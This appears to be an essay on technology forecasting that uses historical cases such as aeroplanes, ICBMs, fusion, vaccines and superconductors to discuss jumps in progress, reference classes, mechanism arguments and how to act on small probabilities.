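One good reason to expect a jump is that a technology is approaching a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the liner that held the transatlantic speed record in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, because none could fly far enough. When a modified bomber finally made the crossing, the record rose by all those gains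 at once.

This jump would have surprised someone who followed only the speed of liners, but anyone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have foreseen it. The Daily Mail had offered a large prize for the flight before the First World War interrupted the competition, and several teams were preparing to try when the bomber succeeded.

With ballistic missiles, the laws of motion make a jump almost unavoidable. After a short burst of power, a ballistic missile coasts to its target like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the farthest it can travel is

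range = v² / g,

where v is its speed when the engines stop and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles (about 2,600 kilometres), it needs a speed of about 5,000 metres per second, which means moving horizontally at roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft crossing on AI Impacts' list before the missile, in 1945, averaged 288 knots.

A ballistic missile slow enough to avoid a hundred-year jump in speed could not have crossed the ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that at 2,314 knots, just below that threshold, it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The first successful intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged about 10,000 knots in 1957.

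The estimate that the missile was 500 years ahead of the trend assumes that the aircraft speed record would have kept rising by about 18 knots a year. Between 1937 and 1945, the record rose by about 9% a year. At that rate, the missile would have been only about 30 years early, though few people would have expected that pace to last.

The size of this jump was easier to predict than its date. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 200 miles in 1944, and its designers had already drawn up plans for one that could fly 3,000 miles. In August 1945, scientists advising the American air forces concluded that it was possible to build a rocket that could cross the ocean.

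Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime research, disagreed. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, reports that in August Bush doubted a rocket like the V-2 could ever fly more than 1,000 miles. In December he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket "will be impossible for many years". Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, spoke in favour of atomic missiles at the same hearings. The R-7 flew twelve years later, so Bush was too pessimistic in August, but his December forecast was reasonable.

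Bush was also right that such a missile would have made a poor weapon at the time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005), the first atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective within about half a mile, while a missile fired 5,000 miles might have missed by 75 miles. Hydrogen bombs later made warheads much lighter and so powerful that they didn't need to land as close. In 1947 the American general Thomas Power predicted that only subsonic bombers would carry out long-range bombing for the next ten years, and he was right. To estimate when long-range missiles would become useful weapons, a forecaster had to track bomb weight and missile accuracy as well as range.

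### Jumps and faster growth

A jump can also be an early sign of faster progress. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump of ten years or more. In 1956, for example, the British jet Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record by 310 miles an hour, a 19-year jump. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year and then rose by 129 a year.

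Part of this link comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a record has been rising by one unit a year and then starts rising by 20 units a year. After a year, it has risen as much as it would have in 20 years at the old rate, which counts as a 19-year jump even though only the pace has changed. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

Forecasters also need to know how often a jump leads to faster growth. Of the 20 trends that had a jump of some kind, 14 (70%) had a sharp change in growth that coincided with a jump. That is high enough to take seriously, but there are exceptions. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders more than doubled the record height within about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

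### Is everything smooth on some graph?

A critic of Sempere's count argued that the distinction between jumps and smooth progress is almost useless, because a researcher with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can make nearly anything look continuous. The critic noted that coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

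Whether a technology counts as a jump depends on the measure. The first transatlantic cable was a 2,100-year jump for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Someone can pick a measure to find a jump as easily as to explain one away, so forecasters should choose a measure that matters to the decision before they look at the data.

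AI Impacts searched hardest for missing records of progress just before apparent jumps, yet ten large jumps remained. It also found that some famous inventions were less sudden than their reputations suggest. Penicillin, for example, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

The critic's question about the Aztecs is harder to dismiss, because smooth progress gives no warning to people who can't see it. Sempere gave the example of radar, which improved through several versions during the Second World War. Its makers could follow each step, while German submarine crews found that their boats had become much less effective.

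### How past technology forecasts scored

Nearly every technology in these counts was eventually built. To find out how often promised technologies failed to arrive, we need lists that forecasters made in advance.

The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2017) estimates that about 45% came true. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged that fewer than half were good and timely.

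These scores are rough, because many of the forecasts were vague and nobody recorded how obvious each one seemed in 1967. Still, failures slightly outnumbered successes on a list of innovations that well-informed people considered very likely. Anyone who dismissed the whole list would have been wrong nearly half the time, and the best single probability to assign to every item would have been about 45%.

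A forecaster who took the field into account could have done better. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, a much higher share than in the other fields.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye 2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

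A numerical trend can still mislead people about what it will make possible. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that only 7% of those by the inventor Ray Kurzweil were accurate. Luu says Kurzweil relied on exponential progress continuing, interpreted facts too generously, and expected technology to solve almost everything. A trend in computer chip speeds may be good evidence that chips will get faster, but it is much weaker evidence about when a product that needs faster chips will work.

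Scoring a list misses the breakthroughs left off it, so we also have to start from what happened and look for earlier predictions. AI Impacts found six large, robust jumps since 1900. Three of them, transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, had public believers years in advance, though eminent people doubted the technology behind them. Hardly anyone expected a fourth, the yttrium superconductor, until the year before its discovery, when Bednorz and Müller found the first copper-oxide superconductor.

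## What separated good reference classes from bad ones

Large jumps are rare, so a forecaster needs a way to tell which predicted breakthroughs deserve a higher probability than the base rate. The table compares twelve predictions. In the third column, "count" means an argument from how often similar attempts failed or how long they took, and "trend" means an extrapolation of past progress.

| Prediction and date | Past cases people cited | Main ground for doubt | Obstacle that mattered | Gone by then? | Outcome |
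|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Failed flying machines | Mechanism, count | Control in the air | Yes | Flew that December |
| Atomic power, 1933 | Proton experiments | Mechanism | No known reaction that multiplied neutrons | No | Chain reaction in 1942 |
| Fusion power, 1955 | Fission reactors, hydrogen bomb | Mechanism | Plasma lost its heat | No | No power plant by 2026 |
| AI that can do any human work, 1965 | Early AI programs | Trend | Programs handled only narrow tasks | No | Missed its 1985 deadline |
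| Smallpox eradication, 1966 | Four other campaigns | Count | Hidden sources of infection | Smallpox had none | Last natural case in 1977 |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | Earlier vaccines | Mechanism | Patients don't clear the virus | No | No vaccine by 2026 |
| Copper-oxide superconductor, April 1986 | Earlier records and false alarms | Count, trend, mechanism | Weak pairing of electrons in known metals | Nobody knew | Confirmed by December |
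| Polio eradication, 1988 | Smallpox | Mechanism | Hidden infections | No | Still spreading in 2026 |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | A withdrawn claim from 1926 | Mechanism | Nuclei repel each other | No | Never reliably reproduced |
| COVID-19 vaccine within a year, 2020 | Earlier vaccines | Count | Waiting for money and permission | Yes | Authorised that December |
| LK-99 superconductor, 2023 | Earlier room-temperature claims | Count | Heat breaks up electron pairs | No | Refuted within weeks |
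| AI solving a Millennium problem, 2025 | Rate at which mathematicians solved them | Count | Few specialists, working slowly | Largely | Solved in September 2026 |

Attempts mostly succeeded when the obstacle had gone and failed when it hadn't. Atomic power and the copper oxides are the exceptions.

### Did the failures share a cause?

A past failure is evidence about a new attempt only if the same thing could make both fail. The campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria each failed for a reason that didn't apply to smallpox. Earlier work on coronavirus vaccines had stalled for lack of interest, and the pandemic removed that obstacle.

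Past successes need the same check. The speed of fission misled Bhabha about fusion, and smallpox was a poor precedent for polio eradication, because the new projects faced obstacles that the earlier ones hadn't.

This test is hard to use when nobody knows the cause yet. Gorgas could not have known in 1901 that monkeys carried yellow fever. Wilbur Wright correctly blamed lack of control for earlier failures, but he didn't yet know that the standard figures for lift were wrong too. The test also couldn't settle the copper-oxide claim in April 1986. Earlier reports of high-temperature superconductors had come from experiments that nobody could reproduce, and only other laboratories could show whether this one was reproducible.

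### One obstacle or twenty

A measurement is the best evidence that an obstacle is gone. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 controlled glides in 1902, and physicists counted the neutrons from fission in the spring of 1939.

But the Soviet tokamak T-3 also passed a measured test, and there is still no fusion power plant, because plasma losses were only one of many obstacles. Suppose a project has two independent requirements left and a 90% chance of meeting each. Its chance of success is 81%, and meeting one requirement raises that to 90%. With 21 requirements, the number in the American fusion plan of 1976, the chance is 11%, and meeting one raises it to only 12%. A forecaster should therefore ask how much remains to be done, which for the Wrights in early 1903 was mainly an engine and propellers.

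An obstacle can also disappear without warning. A forecaster who waited for evidence that someone had removed it would have given atomic power almost no chance until the discovery of fission in December 1938. Laplace's rule at least gives some probability to such surprises.

### Better results and bigger budgets

Steady improvement is persuasive but often misleading evidence that a breakthrough is near. AI's scores on hard mathematics problems rose rapidly before it solved a Millennium problem. Fusion's triple product also rose rapidly, but no power plant has followed, and polio cases have fallen to a few dozen a year without reaching zero. The record temperature for superconductivity had hardly risen for more than a decade when Bednorz and Müller made their discovery.

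Past improvement is a better guide when the forecaster knows how much more is needed to reach the goal and what comes after it. JET's 1997 result is good evidence that SPARC can break even, but much weaker evidence about whether fusion can produce cheap electricity.

Increases in effort can also mislead forecasters. Government money sped up COVID-19 vaccines but has not produced an HIV vaccine. In the early 1960s the WHO spent far more on malaria than on smallpox, so a forecast based on budgets would have wrongly predicted that malaria would be eradicated first. Money reliably speeds up work when people already know the steps. It can also pay more people to look for a missing idea, but nobody can say how long they will take to find it.

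### How much a failure should count

A failed attempt is informative only if it had a real chance of success. Let q be the chance that one attempt would succeed if the goal were within reach. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that the goal is within reach by

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Let q be the chance that an attempt would succeed if the breakthrough were possible. If q is 50%, four failures divide the odds that it is possible by 16. If q is 5%, four failures reduce those odds by only about a fifth, and it takes 54 failures to divide them by 16. Many of the flying machines that failed before 1903 had a low q because their builders had no good way to control them.

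The eight large HIV vaccine trials were serious attempts. Suppose each had a 30% chance of showing strong protection if vaccines of those types could work. Eight failures then divide the odds that such vaccines can work by about 17. The failures are weaker evidence against new designs that train the immune system in a different way.

However, a short record of failure is not evidence that success is near. There had been few failures when Bhabha and Simon made their forecasts, but both predicted success much too early.

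### What a mechanism argument can settle

Newcomb's argument covered flying machines of a fixed design, Rutherford's covered protons, and Cohen and Anderson's covered electrons paired by vibrations. Each argument ruled out at most one approach, but people took it to rule out every approach.

The argument against cold fusion was much stronger because it covered every known way for two deuterium nuclei to fuse and predicted a number of neutrons that physicists could check.

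Mechanism arguments for a technology have a different weakness. Physicists were right in 1955 that fusion could release energy, but they could infer almost nothing from that about when anyone would build a power plant.

In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues for detailed models through an invented dialogue between Plato and a critic. The critic points out that very few possible arrangements of metal and fuel would land on the Moon, so the engineers who first did it must have worked out in advance which ones would. Plato replies that we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have a good record.

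Plato's reply suggests checking how often calculations of a given kind have proved correct. Plasma physicists in the 1950s had a poor record, whereas the Wrights' wind-tunnel figures had proved accurate in a full-size glider.

### Whether, when and at what cost

People who disagree about a breakthrough may be answering different questions. In 2020, hardly anyone thought a COVID-19 vaccine was impossible, but people disagreed about when it would arrive. Bohr wrongly thought that nobody would build an atomic bomb, but he was nearly right about how much effort it would take.

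Different questions about a technology need different evidence. Physical laws mostly help show whether it is possible, past waiting times help show when it might arrive, and records of cost overruns help show what it will cost. Whether fusion is possible is close to settled. But if there is a one-in-three chance of a fusion power plant by 2046, and a 30% chance that such a plant could compete on price, the chance of competitive fusion power by then is only 10%. Someone can therefore be confident that fusion works and still be very doubtful about investing in it.

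### The dispute over the outside view

In 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about how much past cases can guide forecasts of new technology. In the thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky answered that an outside view requires a ready-made record of "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing", which did not exist for the arrival of AI.

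Hanson suggested building a reference class from predictions of events that the predictors themselves called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that people who already have an opinion will invent a class that supports it, and asked why not count predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

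A crude count would have worked well for LK-99 but badly for fusion power in 1955, when Laplace's rule would have given a forecast as optimistic as Bhabha's.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, compares a sound outside view to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. Students' homework fits this comparison because the same student faces much the same task each month. Self-improving AI does not fit, and people have put it in different classes, one of which will look obvious afterwards whatever happens. One LessWrong user grouped it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson preferred the class of sudden increases in growth, which contains animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have picked the origin of life and the start of human design.

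Hanson's class is also very small, so the forecast rests on only three ratios between successive doubling times. By the figures Yudkowsky quotes, the doubling time became between 57 and 267 times shorter at each step. Applying those ratios to the present doubling time of 15 years gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months for the next period, while Yudkowsky reports Hanson's own estimate as one to two weeks.

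In the comments, Hanson objected that he had argued the question at length and never tried to end the discussion. He described a continuum from outside views, which use simple features that many people have found useful, to inside views, which use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted to compare how well each concept, including Yudkowsky's "self-improving", had worked in the past. Yudkowsky preferred to list the underlying events without their labels and ask how much those events implied.

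That exercise would have helped in 1966. Without the label "eradication campaigns", the record is of efforts against worms that lived in soil, a virus that lived in monkeys, an infection that often had no symptoms and mosquitoes that survived DDT. Those efforts imply little about whether smallpox would be eradicated.

*The Outside View isn't magic* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that disputes over reference classes end once people have a good explanation. For example, if a government rewards schools for higher test scores, the scores may rise without children learning more. Someone could predict this by looking at other targets that went wrong, but anyone who understands that schools can raise scores without teaching more doesn't need the comparison, and can also tell when a target will be safe. Armstrong distrusts growth patterns like Hanson's because they have few data points and each change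 already has its own explanation. One reader objected that there were no strong reasons to rule out a common cause of the changes.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the method instead. He lists methods that people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods benefit from the term's good reputation, although the evidence for reference classes doesn't support their use.

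Critics answered that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that this is no reason to give it up. One critic found it helpful to keep a general distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from causes. Kokotajlo called the milder advice to be more specific "very sensible" but stood by his original advice.

The famous sceptics' errors are poor evidence against base rates, because few of them used a reference class. Newcomb appealed to a rule about unsolved problems without counting any, Rutherford did a calculation, and *The New York Times* made a joke about birds.

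### What forecasting tournaments have shown

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments between 2010 and 2020. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of such a missile had been in 2017.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to detect comparisons with past cases in forecasters' explanations, based on words like "average" and "last". Forecasters who made more of these comparisons tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in the earlier tournaments and identified the first superforecasters.

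Squaring these figures shows that use of comparisons accounts for about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy. The comparisons may not cause even that much, since careful people may both look up past cases and forecast well for other reasons. People who wrote longer explanations were also slightly more accurate, though Karvetski and colleagues found that length was a weaker predictor. Earlier evidence relied on forecasters' own reports of using comparisons, which matched the program's results only loosely.

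Experiments give better evidence of cause. The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen forecasters up to an hour of training that covered base rates, among other things. In each of four years, they scored 6 to 12% better than untrained forecasters. But in the first year, a separate course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases worked just as well, so some of the benefit may come from any training that makes people think more carefully.

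The tournament questions were also easier than whether a new technology will arrive. Most were settled within a year, 70% of those in 2019 concerned politics or international relations, and only 15 of 399 concerned technology.

Short-term accuracy may be a poor guide to long-term judgement. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the trend.

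Forecasts of AI also look better over one year than over several. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a computer-security test, by 20 percentage points.

### Mixing two classes and a mechanism

*Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes using several reference classes, weighting each one, and then adjusting for special knowledge. A visitor choosing a restaurant similarly combines online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. The essay also recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is more than one.

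Suppose a forecaster in late 1903 wants to estimate the chance of powered flight within five years. Counting failures since Cayley's glider of 1804 gives 5%, and counting only those since 1885 gives 21%. But the forecaster has also read about the Wrights' 1902 glider, and estimates a 90% chance that it will stay controllable with an engine on board, a 90% chance that a light enough engine is available, and an 85% chance that the brothers will finish in time. Multiplying these gives 69%.

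| Weight on record since 1804 | Weight on record since 1885 | Weight on mechanism | Chance of flight within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 18% |
| One third | One third | One third | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 53% |

The forecast depends mostly on how much weight the mechanism gets. If the mechanism's weight stays at one third, moving all the remaining weight from one starting date to the other changes the forecast only from 26% to 37%. The forecast reaches even odds only if the mechanism gets at least 60% of the weight.

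The combined estimate also depends on the averaging method. An equally weighted geometric mean of the odds gives 24% instead of 32%. Averaging counts the failures between 1885 and 1903 twice, because both records include them.

Instead of averaging, the forecaster could start from a base rate and treat the glider as new evidence. Suppose the glider's success was eight times as likely if powered flight was less than five years away as it would be otherwise. Then a base rate of 21% rises to 68%, and one of 5% rises to 30%. The result now depends heavily on the starting date, so the forecaster still has to choose a reference class.

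People can argue about weights as easily as about classes, and can adjust them until they get the answer they want. Writing the weights down before calculating the result helps prevent this. The weights should reflect how well each method has predicted similar things, but in 1903 nobody had collected records of that.

### Famous errors and forgotten successes

After the Wrights flew, the forecaster could have revised the weights. If each method started at one third and the forecaster multiplied its weight by the probability it gave to what happened, the mechanism's weight would have risen to 73%. Repeating this with one famous breakthrough after another would soon push its weight close to 100%.

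Famous dismissals are a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong, because people mostly remember the sceptics who were wrong. Suppose sceptics dismiss 1,000 inventions, and 50 of them later work. A century later, people still repeat 20 of the 50 mistaken dismissals and only 10 of the 950 correct ones. Two-thirds of the famous dismissals are wrong, although the sceptics were right 95% of the time. The even split between success and failure in the twelve predictions above is no better as an estimate, since nobody drew them at random.

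Famous errors can also become more extreme in the retelling, as Rutherford's "moonshine" remark did. Collections of hype have the opposite bias because they leave out modest forecasts that came true.

To measure how often scepticism fails, researchers need lists made before the results were known. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list is one, but it contains only innovations they considered very likely. A list of everything inventors proposed that year would probably have had a much lower success rate.

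Hindsight also makes obstacles look clearer than they were. In *The Outside View's Domain*, the critic says that anyone can see that writing a textbook is harder than Christmas shopping. Plato replies that the first textbook author in history would have argued the reverse, since a writer doesn't have to deal with crowded shops. Naming control as the obstacle to flight is similarly easy now that we know who succeeded.

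Some people, including Wilbur Wright in 1901, identified the right obstacle in advance. But Newcomb was just as specific that year when he asked for a lighter and stiffer metal, so a forecaster at the time would have had to decide whom to believe.

### Acting on a small chance

If forecasters fear missing a breakthrough, it is better to weigh the harm from each possible mistake when deciding what to do than to raise the breakthrough's probability. If being caught unprepared is 50 times as bad as having to prepare, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 40% should then both prepare, and they don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

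In 1905 the War Department could have sent an officer to Ohio to check the Wrights' claim that they had flown, for the price of a train ticket. A working aeroplane would have been so useful to an army that the trip was worthwhile even if there was only a 1% chance they were telling the truth, though that chance would not have justified ordering a hundred aeroplanes.

Caution can also make sense when one kind of error would do more harm than the other. A government might reasonably fund fusion research on a one-in-three chance of a power plant by 2046, because the benefit could be enormous. But its electricity planners should assume there will be no fusion plants by then, because wrongly counting on fusion could cause blackouts, while wrongly ruling it out would leave the country with some unneeded power stations.
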